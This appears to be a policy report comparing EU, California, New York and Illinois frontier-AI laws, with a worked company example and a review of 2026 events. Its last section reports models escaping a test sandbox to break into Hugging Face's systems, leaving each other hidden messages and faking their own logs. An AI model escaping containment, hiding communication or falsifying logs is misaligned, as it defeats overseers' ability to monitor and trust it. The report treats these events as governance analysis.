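The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its subsections start later. The duty to have a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The growing company in the earlier example, which qualifies on January 1, 2028, needs a framework immediately, but its audit duty doesn't begin until March 31. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may take a while to appear.

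The Illinois statute sets no separate start date for transparency reports and incident reports, so those duties begin with the Act in January 2027, as do the whistleblower protections and the summaries about internal use. A sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to contradict this by putting both kinds of report under the 2028 date as well.

A large developer that releases a model in Illinois in 2027 must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, although Illinois won't require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, these developers will already have frameworks, because California has required them since January 2026.

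Illinois also copied New York's disclosure statement, with the same owners' list and the same $1,000 a day, but companies must renew it every year. It requires developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Illinois and California both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, in nearly the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts the channel as another way in which Illinois goes beyond California. Of the three states, only New York has no whistleblower provisions.

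A company can satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. The standard must include independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting and don't mention audits.

In May 2026, before Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors introduced a bill to bring outside checks to New York. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) would require large developers to hire a verifier every year and, from 2029, to choose one accredited by the state. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary. Both rules would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient verifier.

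### One standard or three

Law firms that advise AI developers disagree about the three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine and DLA Piper see an emerging national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The triggers fit the first description because they are almost identical, so a company that qualifies as large in one state will normally qualify in all three. The duties have diverged, which fits the second.

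| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
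| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

A company can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. It can write one detailed framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor. It must still file with three sets of officials, a small burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. The shared trigger makes this possible. If New York had kept its compute-spending test, some companies would have faced the full duties there but only the basic ones in California. By copying the trigger, the three states also avoided a disagreement over definitions and scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, observes that such disagreements can look minor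 but have often blocked legislation.

Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, called the alignment of New York's RAISE Act with California's law a positive step that would reduce the patchwork of state laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies and complained that such laws bury the technology in paperwork. That complaint is hard to sustain for the leading developers, because California's legislature found that the major ones already had frontier AI frameworks as an industry practice, and a system card that a company would publish anyway can serve as its transparency report. Their new costs are mainly the audits and the fees. A company that has just passed $500 million and has never written a framework would be affected much more.

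The sponsors in New York had lost more than they acknowledged. State Senator Andrew Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Assembly Member Alex Bores said it proved that SB 53 was only a first step. City & State New York pointed out that the revenue test leaves out companies that have raised millions or billions from investors but sell little, as well as foreign developers with lower revenues, such as Chinese ones. These companies still owe the basic duties if they pass 10^26 operations, but the state can't fine them for ignoring those duties.

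A more fundamental objection is that states shouldn't regulate the development of frontier models at all. An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, compares AI with pork. A farmer can build separate pens to meet California's rules on raising pigs, but a lab can't afford to train one model for California and another for everyone else, so any change that a state forces on training affects users across the country and abroad. This is a serious argument against a law that tells companies how to train. It would also have had some force against New York's ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, since a company might have had to retrain a model to comply. The laws that the three states ended up with require a company to write its own safety rules, follow them and report on the results. The argument is much weaker against these laws because a company can do all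 of that with a single model.

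## One developer followed through 2027 under all four laws

This section compares the four laws by following an invented company through 2027. The company had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and has never trained a frontier model. It has researchers in California, New York and Illinois and a small office in Dublin, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On December 15, 2026, it settles on a plan to train a model with 800 billion parameters, using 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, or 1.1 × 10^26 in all.

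Training starts on January 4, 2027, and ends in late April. Staff start using the model in May, and the public starts in August. The company trains it further in October and sells a small distilled version in November. In December a customer fine-tunes the large model.

### January: training starts

The first duty is due before training. The planned training compute is eleven times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the European Commission by December 29. The Commission accepts any estimate the company believes is accurate within 30 percent, which here means anything from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU's threshold, but it includes the American threshold, and the state laws allow no margin of error.

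The state laws also don't explain how to count compute. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train separate reward models, which score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If half of the company's reinforcement learning compute went to training reward models, its EU total would be only 9.5 × 10^25. The state laws count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes reward models, but a company that wanted to stay under 10^26 could argue otherwise.

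Under the state laws, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training on January 4, not when it plans to train. Its 2026 revenue makes it a large frontier developer at the same moment, and California and New York immediately require it to have a frontier AI framework. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also bars it from developing the model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so it has to file one before it legally becomes a large frontier developer.

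The Illinois law is less clear about when coverage begins. The California and New York laws count the compute a developer "has used, or intends to use". The Illinois law omits the words about intention and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with enough compute. The company could argue that it hasn't begun to train a frontier model until the total passes 10^26, two thirds of the way through the reinforcement learning in April. That reading would make the word "initiates" nearly redundant, so the safe course is to file the Illinois disclosure statement in January too. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028.

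### May: employees start using the model

By May the model's total training compute has passed 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model in all three states. Their laws have several rules about internal use but don't define the term. A company's framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, and in California and New York the company must carry out whatever review its framework describes.

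The company must also send each state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording doesn't itself require an assessment, but California and New York require the company to explain in its framework how it assesses these risks, and to follow that framework. Illinois has no such requirement in 2027, so a company that made no assessment would have no summary to send.

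The summaries are due every three months unless the company uses another reasonable schedule. In California, according to the text on GovBuddy, the company chooses that schedule itself and informs the state in writing. In New York, the company has to request it, and the office has to agree. The Illinois provision ends with "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which might apply to the schedule or only to later updates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) applies it to the schedule.

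None of the three laws specifies when the first three months begin. If they begin with training, an assessment from late April reaches the states in early July, two months after staff started using the model. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, so the public won't see them.

The EU has no separate rule for internal use. The company owes the release-time duties if its use counts as placing the model on the market, which depends on what the model does:

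- Engineers might use it for experiments and to help design its successor. This looks like research and development, which the Act excludes before a model reaches the market.
- It might check the company's older chatbot, which Europeans pay for, for signs of misuse. If the chatbot service depends on these checks, the Commission would consider the new model to be on the market.
- It might rank applicants for jobs in Dublin. This affects people's rights in the Union, so it counts as well.

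In the last two cases, the EU's release-time duties fall due in May, three months before the public release. The American release-time duties aren't due yet, because no third party has access to the model.

A harder case is a model that only helps the Dublin staff write memos. Recital 97 exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), concludes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

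Losing the exemption doesn't by itself put a model on the market. The Commission's answer concerns a provider that builds its model into an AI system and sells the system or puts it into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it in the Union, so on this reading the memo-writing assistant would be enough to put the model on the market. The 2025 guidelines repeat the rule about systems, but the only internal processes they list are those that are essential or affect people's rights.

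Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, notes that a company could argue the Act doesn't cover internal use of its own model. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that put AI *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. This counterargument has some force, because a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. But it would let a company use its most dangerous models inside the EU indefinitely without any duties under the Act for those models, which recital 97 was apparently meant to prevent.

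### Can the EU's duties start before release?

The same uncertainty applies during training. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with pre-training, so the company should be assessing systemic risks and protecting the weights from January. But training is a form of development, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service.

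Apollo has published two versions of its analysis. In one, it lists pre-training and post-training among the activities outside the Act's scope. In the other, it mentions only experimentation and planning, and concludes more cautiously that these don't in themselves trigger the Act.

The exclusion can't be complete, because the company has to notify during training. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the other duties as enforceable only at release but covering the whole period since January. In August the company would then have to show that it had been assessing the model's risks all along. Recital 97 supports this reading, since a company that starts with research must still comply if it later markets the model.

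Another reading makes the duties depend on the company's plans. The guidelines' transitional rules refer to providers that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, and this company has intended to do so since December. If the AI Office became worried in March, only this reading would clearly let it act then. The guidelines don't settle which reading is correct. They say the AI Office "encourages close informal cooperation" during training, which is softer than their language on notification.

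This company has less room to argue because it signed the Code. Signatories commit to using systemic risk to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, as well as its release and use, according to the list of commitments on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

If an intruder copied the model's weights in June and nobody was hurt, the AI Office would consider this a serious incident, but none of the states would require a report. The EU's incident duty therefore covers more kinds of events than the states' duties do, though it is less certain to apply in June.

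### August: the public release

All three states require a transparency report before or at release. One document can satisfy them all if its risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

Giving outsiders early access to the model could make the report due sooner. Access doesn't count as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model or, in Illinois, to research it. If the company lets a university group use the model in July to study how students learn, the report is probably due a month earlier in all three states, because the research isn't about the model. If the group studies how the model itself works, Illinois exempts the access, but California and New York might not.

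In the EU, the company must prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. Because it signed the Code, it must also send the AI Office a Model Report. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative there before placing the model on the EU market.

The company can't easily postpone these duties by launching in America first. If an American customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in France, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. The developer is then the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU. Similarly, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models users in those states can access.

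### October: a better version

The company trains the model with another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. In the EU this is still the same model. The company updates its documentation and, under the Code, reassesses the risks before making a materially changed version available. It doesn't have to notify the Commission again.

The states require another transparency report if the new version is "substantially modified", and a large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides this. Suppose the framework sets the threshold at a 25 percent increase in compute. The October training added about 9 percent, so no report is due. If the test is instead whether the model has become clearly better at hacking, the same training might require a report. Either test would meet the requirement to describe how the developer decides. A state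 attorney general could object that a company can't define a statutory phrase however it likes, but the statutes don't provide another definition.

Smaller frontier developers have even less guidance. They too must report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so nothing defines "substantially modified" for them.

### November: a small copy

The distilled model has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text that the large model generated. Its own training takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, a tiny fraction of the American threshold.

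The state laws don't mention distillation, but they count the compute behind a "preceding foundation model" when the developer modifies it. If the small model started from fresh weights, it is hard to call that a modification of the large one, so the company probably doesn't have to file a report on it. If the company instead cut parts out of the large network and retrained the rest, the small model looks much more like a modified version. The large model's compute would then count, and the company might have to file a report.

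The EU guidelines also leave open whether the small model continues the large one's life, with the full systemic-risk duties, or is a new model. A new model's total leaves out the parent's training, but it includes the compute used to *write* the training text, since that text isn't public. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. The calculation is:

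- Writing the text: 2 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24
- Training the small model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23
- Total: about 3.4 × 10^24

That is below 10^25, so the company would owe only the lighter duties for general-purpose models. With 6 trillion tokens, the total would be just over 10^25, and the small model would be presumed to have systemic risk on either reading. Leaving out the parent's training helps the company less than it appears, because running a large parent also takes a lot of compute.

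### December: a customer's version

The customer uses 2 × 10^25 operations. A third of the original compute is about 3.7 × 10^25 for the August version, or 4 × 10^25 if the October training counts, so the customer is below the limit and doesn't become a provider in the EU. But if the developer has kept its compute secret and the customer can't estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. The customer has used about six times that, so it would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

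If the customer fine-tuned the model through the developer's API, the developer might count as the modifier, and the customer's copy would then be another version of the developer's own model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility may depend on how much someone changes the model and who has operational control of the modified model.

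California and New York count only the compute that a person has used or intends to use, so the customer isn't a frontier developer there. The Illinois definition omits those words. A frontier model's compute includes its original training and later fine-tuning, so the total for the customer's copy is 1.4 × 10^26, and the customer has arguably "trained" it. On that reading, a bank with $600 million in revenue could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model, and would need an auditor in 2028. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this. Latham & Watkins considers the three states' definitions materially identical, and a court would probably agree, but the Illinois wording doesn't rule out this reading as firmly as California's does.

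### The whole year

| 2027 | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | Notice already due in December; risk assessment and security from now on, though Article 2(8) casts doubt on this | Framework and whistleblower channel | Framework and disclosure statement | Disclosure statement and whistleblower channel, probably from now |
| May: internal use | Depends on the use; unclear for purely internal work | Risk summaries every three months or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same, probably with the state's agreement |
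| August: release | Documentation, training summary, Model Report, EU representative | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
| October: further training | Updated documents; reassessment if the change is material | New report if "substantially modified" | Same | Same |
| November: distilled version | Unclear: full or lighter duties | Probably nothing if trained from fresh weights | Same | Same |
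| December: customer's fine-tuning | Customer owes nothing if it can find or estimate the original compute | Customer owes nothing | Customer owes nothing | Customer probably owes nothing |

### If the reinforcement learning wasn't planned

Suppose the December plan covered only pre-training, and managers decided on April 1 to add the reinforcement learning. In the EU, the notice would report 8.0 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^26, but the company's duties would be the same.

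Under the state laws, the company has no duties as a frontier developer for the first three months. On April 1 it has already started training the model and now intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, so California and New York cover it from that day, before the reinforcement learning begins. It needs a framework immediately. In Illinois it could argue for a date later in April, when the total passes the threshold.

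This gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague. A company can budget for 9.9 × 10^25 operations, see how the model turns out, and put off its state duties until it decides to continue. A prosecutor can't observe a company's intentions and would need evidence such as internal budgets or chip reservations.

The difference grows if the company adds the reinforcement learning in October, after the release. The August model is below 10^26, so its release needs no transparency report in any state, and the company owes no summaries about its internal use over the summer. The October version is the company's first frontier model. It needs a report because it is new, regardless of the framework's provisions on substantial modifications.

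### If the company never releases the model

Under the state laws, the company still needs a framework, disclosure statements and a whistleblower channel, and must still send risk summaries and report critical safety incidents. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly audit as long as the company's revenue stays above $500 million. The only state requirement that doesn't apply is the transparency report, so the public can read the company's general rules but may never learn that this model exists.

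In the EU, the outcome depends on how the Act applies to internal use, which is disputed. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that never does this isn't a provider. Using the model to check a chatbot for European customers would probably make the company a provider. Using it to trade on the financial markets, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, might not, because no customer depends on the trading and it is hard to identify anyone whose rights it affects. Only the broad reading of recital 97 would clearly cover the trading, and only if the company used the model in the Union.

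So the EU law could fail to cover a powerful model that all three state laws cover, even though the Commission treats the EU duties as starting at pre-training. The state laws do better here because a company's status under them doesn't depend on releasing a model.

### Who decides what counts as a new model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law shouldn't depend on the answer to this question. Developers build new models by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to old ones. A law that required a disclosure for every small adjustment would be unworkable. A looser test could miss the changes that matter, since nobody is sure which technical features create the risks.

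They suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it described the decision as a new model, an update or a new way of connecting old models.

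They apply the same idea to model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The law could require up-to-date specs covering everything a company offers to the public and let the company decide how many to write.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a "substantial" gain, as they acknowledge. But a wrong decision does less harm, because the next regular report should include whatever the company failed to disclose. With reports every three months, the public or a regulator would know about the October improvement by January at the latest.

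The state laws only partly avoid this problem. Companies must review their frameworks every year and send regular summaries about internal use, and they can do both without distinguishing one model from another. They can't do that with the transparency report, which is due only for a new or substantially modified model. The states let large developers decide which models qualify, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would, but here the decision has legal consequences. If the company decides that its October version isn't substantially modified, it never has to publish a report on that version. The regular summaries don't replace the report, since they concern internal use and aren't public.

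The states also need to identify models to add up compute. A developer has to know whether new training continues a "preceding foundation model" or starts another one, because that can determine whether the law covers the company.

The EU avoids the question for a provider's own updates by treating everything from one pre-training run as one model. The question then returns at the edges, with distilled models and customers' versions. (The Act also has rules on "substantial modification" of AI *systems*, the products that companies build with models. In an example from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, someone repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk area. This can create new duties even if the underlying model hasn't changed.)

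The Code's reassessment is the strongest existing safeguard for the October version, but the results go to the AI Office. If the company decides that California's report is due, that report will be more useful to customers and researchers because it is public.

### Models that keep learning

All of these rules assume that a developer finishes training a model before offering it to users. A future model might instead adjust its weights every day as people use it.

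Suppose the company releases its model after 8 × 10^25 operations and the model then learns from 50 billion tokens a day. With 800 billion parameters, this takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations daily, so the total passes 10^26 after 83 days. The company would then become a frontier developer without starting a new training run. If it had planned the daily learning from the beginning, it would arguably have been one from the first day of training, because it intended to use that much compute. The statutes don't specify how far ahead to count planned compute.

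The EU texts give different indications of whether compute used for learning after release counts. Recital 111 describes the relevant compute as going into improvements "prior to deployment", which suggests that it doesn't. But under the guidelines, providers are to track compute throughout a model's life and include any that directly contributes to changing its weights. This excludes compute used only to answer questions, but it would be harder to apply if the same computation both answered a user and taught the model something. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should take account of how densely a model's weights change before and after deployment, and how it would draw the boundary.

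Duties that apply at release would work least well, because no single day's learning would substantially modify the model, though a year's might. A company could address this in its framework by comparing the current model with the last one it reported on, perhaps monthly, and publishing a new report when the difference is large enough. The state laws would allow this but don't require it.

The EU's continuous duties suit a continually learning model better, because the Code already lets companies schedule evaluations by date and generally requires an updated Model Report every six months for the most capable models. The Code's rule that companies must complete a new assessment before making a deliberate change would be harder to follow, because it isn't clear whether switching on continual learning is one deliberate change or a new one every day.

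This would be harder still if each large customer had a separate copy that learned from its own documents. One pre-training run could then lead to thousands of different models within a few months. If the developer kept control of the weights, the Commission could treat the copies as one model, but a single risk assessment would hardly describe them all. If the customers held the weights, each would have to track its own compute against the one-third threshold. A regular company report would at least have a clear due date, but the company would still have to find out what its thousands of copies had learned.

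## 2026: what the first year in force showed

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, requiring large frontier developers to have a published framework. Anthropic published its framework on December 19, 2025, the first major company to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI published a new version of its own on December 30. Several competitors already had similar documents, since twelve companies had published them after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

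It is harder to say whether every company that needed a framework had one on time, because California doesn't publish a list of the companies its law covers or require them to register. New York will publish such a list from 2027. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

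*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks just before California's SB 53 took effect, using 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risk. A framework could score badly and still comply with SB 53, because the law lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the standards to the company.

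The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and France's Mistral all failed. Mistral came last, even though it signed the Code of Practice and its home market is the EU, which has the strictest of the four laws. But the grades also reflect things that no law requires, such as technical safety research.

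### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow that framework. The framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

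OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had given this explanation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

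The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which backed SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the model appears to have followed by early December.

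The two sides mostly disagree about the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework but has no rule for interpreting unclear wording. The framework does little to constrain a release if the company can settle the meaning in a report published the same day. If OpenAI's explanation was in fact a change to the framework, the 30-day rule would have let the company release the model before publishing the new text.

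OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level. OpenAI treated it as high to be careful, which counts in the company's favor. A state that penalized OpenAI for the consequences of that choice would give other developers a reason to wait for proof before classifying a model as dangerous.

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's compliance with its framework only because the model's release produced a public document to compare with it. The duty to comply is continuous, but if OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, outsiders would have had no such document to check.

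### Changing the framework between releases

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines what companies disclose when they rewrite their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could find, split the texts into 710 individual commitments, and traced each one from version to version across twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result.

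Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the company, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For each material change in these eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some explanations mentioned the general kind of commitment without saying how it had moved. Zhu counted these partial announcements as silent on a strict reading but not on a lenient one:

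- Strict: (118 silent + 134 partly announced) / 392 material changes = 64 percent
- Lenient: 118 / 392 = 30 percent

Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, companies left 70 percent of these changes unannounced, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Companies seem to mention most kinds of weakening somewhere, but in vaguer terms than they use for strengthening.

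Claude models did most of the coding, including the checks on it, and no person other than Zhu coded independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Two additional Claude models judged what companies had announced, but their agreement with Zhu was below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Their overall rates were similar to his, so those rates are more reliable than the classification of any one change.

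Six of the revisions date from 2026:

| Revised framework | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
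| Naver, version 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

#### Did the duty to justify changes help?

SB 53's duty to justify material changes began in January 2026. Zhu compared the three explained revisions from before that date with the five from after it and found that the strict rate of silence rose from 60 to 67 percent. The later figure is 66 percent when it excludes Naver, a Korean company that the California law may not cover, and Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic says isn't its SB 53 document.

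There are too few revisions for the rise to mean much, but there is no sign of a fall. This may be because the law's wording lets a company explain at length why it rewrote its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, so this can't be very burdensome.

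The law had one visible effect, and it was unhelpful. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months about how its framework should improve. The 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months, a change Microsoft describes in its list of changes as aligning with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU's Code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft had been doing more than was required and cut back to the minimum.

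Meta's revision is an example of disclosure working well. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model at the "high" risk level, while the new one allows release if Meta has adequate safeguards. Meta states this plainly in its list of changes. Critics can see the change and object to it, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop it.

xAI's June revision is the clearest candidate for a breach. It replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a particular test with general language about acceptable risk, and Zhu found no explanation of any kind. If xAI is a large frontier developer and this is the framework it relies on in California, it should have published a justification by the end of July. The state could still disagree with Zhu about what is material, since SB 53 doesn't define the word.

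#### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 drew the most attention. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, and only while it believes that lead is significant. Anthropic announced this change openly, but its explanation of about 14,000 words did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes, on the strict reading. One of the unidentified changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

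Anthropic's old policy also called for a full assessment when a model had become more capable by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a report on risks every three to six months. It announced this schedule but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold test. In its own rules, the company thus moved from a trigger based on the model towards one based on the calendar, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended to legislators.

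None of this necessarily triggered SB 53. Anthropic says that its legal framework in California is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. On that view, Anthropic could weaken the policy without having to justify the change to the state. California could argue that the policy also counts as a frontier AI framework because it describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. But a developer that keeps its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document has a good case that the state can't enforce them. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to that document.

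Anthropic's compliance framework lists its changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against them. The 30-day duty applies to the new text, and removing the old ones doesn't obviously breach it.

In the EU, signatories of the Code must give the AI Office each updated framework within five business days, with an account of how and why it changed. The office therefore has the documents it needs to do Zhu's comparison for every signatory, including versions the public can no longer read.

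### An incident that no one had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal test of hacking ability, so none of the laws' release-time duties applied to it.

California officials said the state's incident-reporting duty didn't apply either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

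KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the gap exists because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations. This is right for most kinds of incident, but the rule on models that deceive their developers requires no injury. That rule also exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

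In late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left each other hidden messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could use those findings to argue that the models had deceived their developer outside any test of deception. The state would then have to decide whether the episode also showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the statute contains no guidance on how to decide that.

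State Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident, and it might have. The checks it required before a model was used didn't apply to evaluation, so they wouldn't have covered this test. But its security and shutdown rules applied even before training, and it had its own requirement to report safety incidents.

The laws in New York and Illinois weren't yet in force. Both set shorter deadlines than California for reporting incidents, but the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet each law's definition, and both states took their main definitions from California.

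The position in the EU is less clear. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed the Code. For the unreleased model, the duty depends on whether the Act applies before a model reaches the market. Any report would have gone to the authorities, not the public. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that a European trade group for small technology firms complained that Europe's response was "silence". The Commission couldn't have fined anyone at that point, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

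OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed more cases of models getting into other organizations' systems without permission. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those either. The public learned of most of these events because a company or a victim chose to publish them. Hugging Face had announced the break-in several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

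OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could examine. It let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigate an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An audit required by law would be more independent, but the only audit requirement enacted, in Illinois, starts in 2028 and does not cover incident reporting.

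#### Officials turned to older laws

Attorneys general didn't wait for a frontier AI law to apply before questioning OpenAI. On August 3, fifteen states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). One of them was Alabama, which has no law like SB 53. It issued a subpoena less than three weeks later, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

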